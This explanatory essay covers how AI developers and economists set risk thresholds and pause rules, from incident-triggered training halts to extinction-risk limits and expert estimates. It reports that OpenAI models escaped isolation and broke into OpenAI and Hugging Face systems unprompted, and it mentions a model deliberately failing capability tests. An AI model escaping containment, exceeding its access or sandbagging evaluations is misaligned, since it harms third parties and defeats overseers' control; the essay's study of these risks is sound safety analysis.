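In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

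In response to the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

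Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a Critical threshold needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may reject its advice. Reaching the threshold therefore does not determine what the company decides. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework, which OpenAI was already rewriting, dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause.

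On 20 September OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Like the groundings of the 737 MAX 9 and the MD-11, these stops followed an event, so nobody had to agree first on the probability of a catastrophe. This approach works only if a smaller event comes before the disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a warning, but a model capable of far more damage might cause a disaster without one.

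The second pause came soon after the first, which is some evidence that the August fixes were incomplete. It could also mean that OpenAI had become better at noticing problems. Counting incidents cannot show which explanation is right unless the monitoring stays the same.

OpenAI has since made smaller stops more routine. Under the August rules, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, so deciding to stop can take about an hour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

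The break-even rule supports a low probability threshold for acting on these alerts. If an interruption costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion security breach, it is worthwhile when the probability of the breach is above 0.1%, so staff who are 99% sure that an alert is false should still pause. The rule does not help with a danger that raises no alert. Part of the monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

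In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, and the company said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen in current ones. Acting on a forecast leaves more time to prepare than waiting for an incident. But outsiders can check whether a model broke into a computer much more easily than they can check a company's expectations, and a company using its own forecast can also choose not to declare a threshold met.

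### The "cannot rule out" standard

Companies have also begun to act when they cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. Similarly, after OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra "may" have critical hacking abilities, it applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model. Under the 30-minute alert rule, uncertainty also leads to a pause.

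Requiring developers to add safeguards unless they can rule out a danger reverses what happened at Davis-Besse, where the inspector general thought the regulator had come to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting the reactor down. It also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a developer with poor tests cannot rule anything out and has to add safeguards. A satellite operator with poor tracking data, by contrast, may get a reassuringly low collision probability and stay on course.

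The standard avoids stating a probability of catastrophe, but a number can still enter through the tests. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate p could still be high enough that this would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails a task in all 300 attempts, a tester can rule out a success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million failed attempts, much as Mantel and Bryan found with mice. Somebody has to choose the success rate and confidence level, and a company can make "ruled out" easier to achieve by choosing lenient ones. The calculation also assumes that the model is trying to succeed, but a model that recognised the test could deliberately fail every attempt at a task it can do.

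How sensible the standard is depends on the response it triggers. Adding security or limiting access sacrifices much less than abandoning a model, so the break-even probability is low and acting on a possibility is reasonable. Abandoning every model whose danger nobody can rule out would repeat Cheney's mistake of letting a small chance justify any response.

The standard also becomes less informative as models improve. Coulton (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. If every new model gets the same treatment, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, though it may still have raised the minimum protection for all of them.

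### Tiers instead of one line

Several thresholds can trigger progressively stronger responses. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a lower threshold might require a company to run more tests, bring in outside evaluators or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto a release. The activity would be forbidden only above a higher threshold.

Less expensive responses have lower break-even probabilities. Take a harm of $1 trillion, and suppose for simplicity that each response would prevent it. Extra testing that costs $10 million is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.001%, a pause that costs $1 billion if it is above 0.1%, and giving up a $50 billion product if it is above 5%. With separate thresholds like these, an estimate that is ten times too high might cause some unnecessary testing without ruining a company. The criteria for asteroids work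 in a similar way.

Companies may define the lower tiers carefully and leave the upper ones for later. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had described the protections required at one safety level but not at the next. A company that reaches an undefined tier has to write the rule while it has a finished model to sell, which removes most of the benefit of committing in advance.

### Upper bounds instead of best guesses

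The National Academies wanted the FAA to compare the whole range of an estimate with its guidelines, and AI developers could do the same. Suppose a model answers 8 of 200 restricted queries. Its score of 4% is below xAI's limit of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. If the policy required the top of that range to be below 5%, the company would have to pay for a test of nearly 2,000 queries to pass with the same score.

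Using the upper bound of a risk estimate works for test scores because more testing narrows the range. It works less well for the probability of a catastrophe, where the range comes mostly from disagreement between experts. The most pessimistic expert would then have a veto, unless somebody chose which experts to leave out, and people would argue about that choice instead. Using the upper bound is also stricter than the break-even rule, which uses the average. A regulator may have good reasons to be stricter with irreversible harm, but it should say so.

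The EU code's safety margin is a less formal version of the same idea. It can cover gaps in the tests that statistics cannot measure, but each company decides how large its margin should be.

### Limits set by governments

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk society should accept, since the public bears it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that in aviation the FAA, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Setting the same limit for every company would also help a cautious one, which otherwise falls behind its rivals each time it stops.

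OpenAI made that last argument in November 2026 when it asked AI companies to agree on shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes restricting how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word fragments probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

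(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options, and a lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is easy to measure, and companies could compare scores if they agreed on the text and the units. But it is a less direct measure of the potential for harm than a test of hacking or biology. Two models with the same perplexity can behave very differently when given tools, and further training can make a model more useful to an attacker without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Like a compute threshold, perplexity seems better suited to deciding which models need closer examination.

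The proposal ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Government limits also have problems. The American flood line has lasted more than 50 years, although the people who set it had no time to calculate its costs and benefits. A limit for AI could become outdated sooner, because AI changes much faster than rivers. Many governments also lack the expertise to verify a company's risk estimates. If only one country enforces a rule, the most dangerous work may move to other countries.

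### Estimates from outside the company

A company that produces the risk estimate can influence the result no matter who sets the limit. Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on independent evaluation, tiered disclosure (giving some audiences more detail than others), and institutions that can keep risk models up to date. Tiered disclosure matters because a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would also help someone make one.

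Outsiders need access to do this well, and they need to be free to report what they find. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve scored zero. Evaluators who depend on a company for their next contract or for access to its next model may also hesitate to publish an alarming risk estimate.

Splitting the estimate among several assessors, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, makes it harder for anyone to aim for a convenient total, but it does not protect against a shared bias. If five assessors each estimate one step towards an attack and each guesses half the true probability, the product is 32 times too low.

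OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. It also says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because it does not yet expect such arguments to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

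A safety case works like a permission limit, since training would wait until somebody had made the case for continuing. It also gives reviewers reasoning to examine, which a bare probability does not. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a regulator independent of the owner reviewed the argument for waiting and still missed the corrosion.

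## Proposed numerical limits for AI catastrophe and the estimates they would be compared with

AI companies' safety policies rarely state what probability of catastrophe would be acceptable, but economists and AI researchers have proposed numbers. Their limits on the risk of human extinction range from about one in three to one in a billion per year. Estimates of the risk range from under 0.01% to 99.9%.

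### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

Jones (2023), an economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. A year of life is worth v years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year of consumption.

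Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ, the annual probability of catastrophe, is below g/v, where g is the growth lost by stopping and v is the value of the lives at risk. If g is 10% and v is 6, this break-even probability is about 1.7% per year.

The limit becomes stricter as people get richer, because they have more to lose. Suppose that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call log utility. Then v rises by g each year, and after T years it has reached v + gT. Society should stop when δ(v + gT) = g, which gives

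**T = 1/δ − v/g**

If δ is 1%, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If δ is 2%, the formula gives −10 years, so society should never use the AI.

Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up". The table applies his formula to some others.

| Extinction risk per year | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
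|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% |

A lower yearly risk leads to a higher total risk, because society keeps taking the risk for more years. The model therefore doesn't produce one acceptable total risk. The model is also hard to take seriously at the top of the table, since 140 years of 10% growth would multiply consumption more than a million times.

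The results change sharply if people are more risk-averse, so that extra consumption loses its value faster. At a yearly risk of 1%, raising risk aversion from 1 (log utility) to 2 cuts the time society should use AI from 40 years to 4.5, and the total risk to 4%. Raising it to 3 cuts the time to 2.4 years and the total risk to 2%.

In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts AI. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly log utility, 4.9% with a risk aversion of 2 and 1.9% with a risk aversion of 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the last two limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because well-being has a ceiling in those versions. With log utility there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

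### The 0.28% limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a much lower number. Their title uses the informal term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction. They compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI does all economically valuable work and growth reaches 30%. They assume a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year, and extinction that happens immediately if it happens at all. On these assumptions, building the AI is worthwhile only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.)

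As in Jones's models, the limit depends heavily on risk aversion. Lowering risk aversion to 1 raises the limit to 45%, and increasing it to 2 reduces the limit to about 1 in 87,000.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from Growiec and Prettner's less visible assumption that well-being is zero at bare subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. If that value is set to 6 and everything else stays the same, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 16%, nearly 60 times the 0.28% limit.

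Jones's value is easier to defend for ordinary risks of death because it comes from values that US policymakers use. But Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept a risk to themselves more readily than the same risk to humanity, since a population can replace individuals who die. Jones also concedes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is far worse could reasonably choose a limit near 0.28%, but would need to argue for that limit directly.

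### Limits borrowed from other fields

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, reasons that if a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He told PC Gamer, in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, that people would accept a chance closer to one in 100 million per year.

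Russell starts from a limit for a meltdown that is stricter than the standard for real reactors. Before anyone found cracks at Davis-Besse, its estimated risk of core damage was roughly 1 in 20,000 per year, about 500 times his limit. But his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people. In a population of eight billion, a risk of one in 100 million per year means 80 expected deaths a year. Kent's limit for physics experiments, which he scaled down in proportion to the number of deaths, was ten million times lower than that risk.

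Russell concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That range is correct if the risk is 10% spread over a century, or about 0.1% per year. If the same 10% is spread over a decade, the range is one million to ten million times. NDTV reported that he has also asked governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", which would avoid applying an extinction limit to lesser harms.

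The physicist Max Tegmark has drawn on Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (May 2025), he and three students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark's estimate is 90%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he wants several companies to calculate it by a standard method, so that their results create political pressure.

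Publishing a Compton constant would give outsiders an estimate to examine, but it would not settle what probability is too high. The constant also measures the chance that AI escapes control, which is a different event from extinction. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could use well-tested theory to compare the energy released with the energy lost, but nobody has an equally well-tested theory of what an AI system more capable than people would do.

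### A 2% limit and the case for 1%

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson sets his at 2%, arguing that humanity faces many other dangers and that AI might save us from them. The figure is his personal judgement, and he does not derive it from a calculation of costs and benefits.

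Häggström illustrates a 1% risk with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. In a later paper, Jones assumes a 1% risk to work out how much to spend on safety. Neither proposes 1% as a threshold for halting AI.

At the $6.5 million per life that Stern and Wiener used for terrorism, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $52,000 trillion. Under the break-even rule, 1% would be the right threshold for a halt that removed the danger entirely only if the halt cost $520 trillion, roughly five times what the world produces in a year. A permanent halt could cost that much if AI would otherwise bring the growth Jones assumes. For a pause that cost $1 trillion and also removed the danger, the threshold would be about 1 in 52,000.

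### What researchers and forecasters estimate

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included several versions of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version, on human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the estimate would exceed a 10% limit if the mean were used but not if the median were. The mean fits the break-even formula if every respondent is equally credible, but a minority of very high answers pulls it up.

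Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% for a similar question. These people had chosen to attend, and two years of rapid progress had passed since the survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to agree on long-term risks. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its 2022 tournament, in which participants made estimates and tried to persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the two groups did not converge, despite prizes for accuracy and months of argument. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the specialists' was 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were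 about 2% and 12%.

Individual researchers gave much higher figures in 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

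| Source | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 |
| Surveyed researchers (2023, median) | 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | over 10% | Extinction | A decade |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated |
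| Alex Turner (2026) | 1 in 3 | AI killing humanity | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving (2026) | about 50% | Everyone dying | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams (2026) | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Turner's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report for Williams's figure.

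These numbers are not directly comparable because they cover such different events and periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists LeCun's figure, notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. Sources can also report different figures for the same person. The same review gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, while Growiec and Prettner give it as about 50%.

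### Why the estimates differ

Growiec and Prettner break the risk into steps. Let p₁ be the probability that AI able to replace all human work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over important decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ that its goals are good at first but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The total risk is

p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

If every step has a probability of 50%, the total is 19%. If p₁ stays at 50% and the others fall to 1%, the total is 0.01%, close to LeCun's figure. These inputs are Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, not the experts' own estimates, but they show how moderate disagreements at each step can multiply into a huge one about the total.

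The formula also shows that many published estimates are the wrong figures to use when deciding whether to halt. The 19% includes a 50% chance that nobody builds the AI. If someone does, the risk is 37.5%, which is the figure to use when deciding whether to build it. A forecaster who expects governments to halt AI in time might give a very low total risk, but citing that estimate as a reason not to halt would be circular. Williams avoids this problem by estimating the risk if no regulation or slowdown occurs.

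Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and another that expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample included few safety researchers, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how common each view is.

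Irving says that he is "not claiming precision" with his 50% and that the figure reflects several unresolved basic disputes about AI. If 50% is his honest average over the possibilities, it should still be used in the break-even formula, even though it is imprecise. An imprecise estimate would normally be a reason to gather evidence before doing anything expensive, but Irving argues for pausing now because he expects the disputes to last until it is too late to change course.

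### How much is known about calibration

Forecasters cannot build a track record on extinction. If it happened, nobody would be left to score their predictions, and if it does not happen for years, that will be consistent with both an estimate of 0.38% and one of 5%. Growiec and Prettner cite a warning that forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, may be too optimistic because points won't matter to anyone if everybody dies.

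The 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions provide some indirect evidence, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. For outcomes that did occur, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Looking only at events that happened makes any forecaster seem too cautious, since even well-calibrated people give some of them low probabilities. But the specialists did better on these outcomes, which is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% somewhat less weight.

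Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it will kill people, and faster progress could also bring better safety research. Specialists disagree about the pace too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in its panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

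Forecasts of smaller harms may be more useful for testing calibration, because some of those harms will happen. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which both experts and superforecasters thought a major harm event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Respondents also gave many of their forecasts under particular scenarios of AI progress. Subtracting the forecast for slow progress from the forecast for fast progress gives a rough estimate of the risk that speed adds, which is more relevant than the total risk when deciding whether to slow down.

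The two groups have disagreed less about AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks than about extinction, perhaps because analysts can test how much a model helps with some of the steps in an attack.

### Which limits would call for a halt

This table compares five of the proposed limits and a 1% rule with five of the estimates. "Halt" means the estimate is above the limit.

| Limit | LeCun, under 0.01% | Superforecasters, 0.38% | Survey median, 5% | Hubinger, over 10% | Irving, about 50% |
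|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, nearly log utility: 35% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Unclear | Halt |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2: 4.9% | Continue | Continue | Halt, barely | Halt | Halt |
| Aaronson: 2% | Continue | Continue | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| A 1% rule | Continue | Continue | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Growiec and Prettner: 0.28% | Continue | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Russell: 1 in 100 million per year | Unclear | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |

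The rows for 1% and 2% are identical, so choosing between those limits would matter less than choosing which estimate to believe. Under Growiec and Prettner's limit, however, even the superforecasters' estimate would be a reason to halt. Spread over the years to 2100, that estimate is about 5 in 100,000 per year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's limit.

LeCun's figure is compatible with Russell's limit only if "under 0.01%" means far less than that. A person can reasonably call a risk negligible without evidence that it is below one in 100 million per year. If developers bear the burden of proof, as Häggström thinks they should, they would have to provide that evidence before release.

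### Dividing 1% among 50 releases

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one model at a time. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk of human extinction with one release, it could presumably take another 2% with the next, and so could its competitors. After 35 such releases, the cumulative risk of extinction would exceed 50%.

A regulator could instead set a total and divide it. Suppose that society will accept a 1% risk from the next 50 major releases by all companies combined. An equal split allows each release

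1% ÷ 50 = 0.02%

or 1 in 5,000. By the accumulation formula used for floods, 50 releases at 1% each would carry a total risk of about 39%.

The regulator can safely add the risks even if they are not independent, because the chance of at least one disaster can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. If all 50 models share one dangerous flaw, the true total may be well below 1%, and the regulator would then be stricter than it intended.

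An equal split is simple but wasteful. If 45 of the releases are minor updates that need only 0.002% each, they use 0.09% in total and leave about 0.18% for each of the five most ambitious models. Companies would have an incentive to describe an ambitious model as a minor update, so someone outside the company would have to check the descriptions.

The regulator also has to divide the 1% total among companies. If five companies plan ten releases each, every company gets 0.2%. A sixth company with the same plans must take a share from the others or push the total to 1.2%. Reserving the shares for existing companies would protect them from new competitors, but giving every newcomer 0.2% would remove the limit on the total. The regulator could auction the shares, but the highest bidder might be the company with the most to gain from taking risks.

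If a release turns out to be harmless, the company might argue that its 0.02% risk has passed and should no longer count against the allowance, much as the nuclear regulator at Davis-Besse considered only the remaining weeks of risk. But if the AI regulator restored the allowance after every harmless release, there would be no limit on the total risk. It therefore needs to keep a running total of the risk from all the releases it has approved, and to stop approving more when that total reaches the limit.

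The biggest difficulty is showing that a risk is as low as 0.02%. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a company's safety argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone creates a 0.02% risk, which is the entire limit. Counting only releases would also miss any danger from models that companies use internally.

### When rivals continue

A company that halts alone may achieve little. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

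Suppose that five similar companies together create a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one stops, the others take over its customers and staff, and the risk falls only to 9.8%. This removes a fiftieth of the risk, so the halt's break-even probability is 50 times as high as for an equally costly halt that removes all of it. If all five stop, the risk might fall to 1%. The joint halt costs about five times as much as one company's halt but reduces the risk 45 times as much. A joint halt can therefore be worthwhile even when each company correctly calculates that stopping alone is not.

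Whether a company passes a 1% limit depends on which risk the limit covers. If five companies each add 0.2%, all of them pass when the limit applies to the risk each one adds, but all have to stop when it applies to the total risk. A company could make its commitment to stop conditional on its rivals doing the same, which would put it at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

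If AI development cannot be stopped, a risk estimate can still help determine how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His model allows for much of the spending not working. With a 1% risk over ten years, it still supports spending 15.8% of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Spending on safety is not worthwhile in the model when the risk is very low and money does little to reduce it.

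### Whose willingness to take the risk counts

Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so in Jones's 2023 model they should be willing to accept more risk for it. With log utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a v of about 3.7 and a yearly risk limit of 2.7%, compared with 1.7% for the average American. At a yearly risk of 2%, the poorer person should want to continue even though the average American should want to stop. This assumes that the poor would share in the growth, which they might not.

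Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who make the decisions are exceptionally willing to take risks. Häggström considers whether everyone exposed to the risk should have to consent, as patients do before an operation. Giving each person a veto would block almost any large project, so he favours democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

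### The costs of a halt

A halt could lead to deaths if it delayed medical advances. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%. This raises the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9% to 29% with a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to about 27% with a risk aversion of 3. Longer lives do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a much larger risk.

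Aaronson's argument that AI could protect humanity from other threats supports the same conclusion. Growiec and Prettner reply that humanity would probably survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that AI could also make some other threats worse, for instance by helping to design deadly pathogens. Aaronson's argument is stronger for threats that people create, such as nuclear war, but even there AI would have to reduce the danger by more than it adds.

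Jones's limits apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. He acknowledges that waiting until AI is safer may be better. Waiting gives up only the benefits AI would have brought in the meantime, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk than a permanent halt would be.

On his assumption about medicine, each year of delay gives everyone an extra 0.5% chance of dying. Counting only deaths among people alive today, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should then support the pause if it would remove more than a twentieth of that risk, while someone who agrees with the superforecasters' 0.38% should oppose it even if it would remove the risk entirely.

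This calculation probably overstates the case for continuing. AI is unlikely to halve the death rate immediately, and better medicine would mostly save older people, while extinction would also kill the young. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause, as long as they eventually got the same medical benefits. But a pause is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer, and a year in which companies merely wait would postpone the risk without reducing it.
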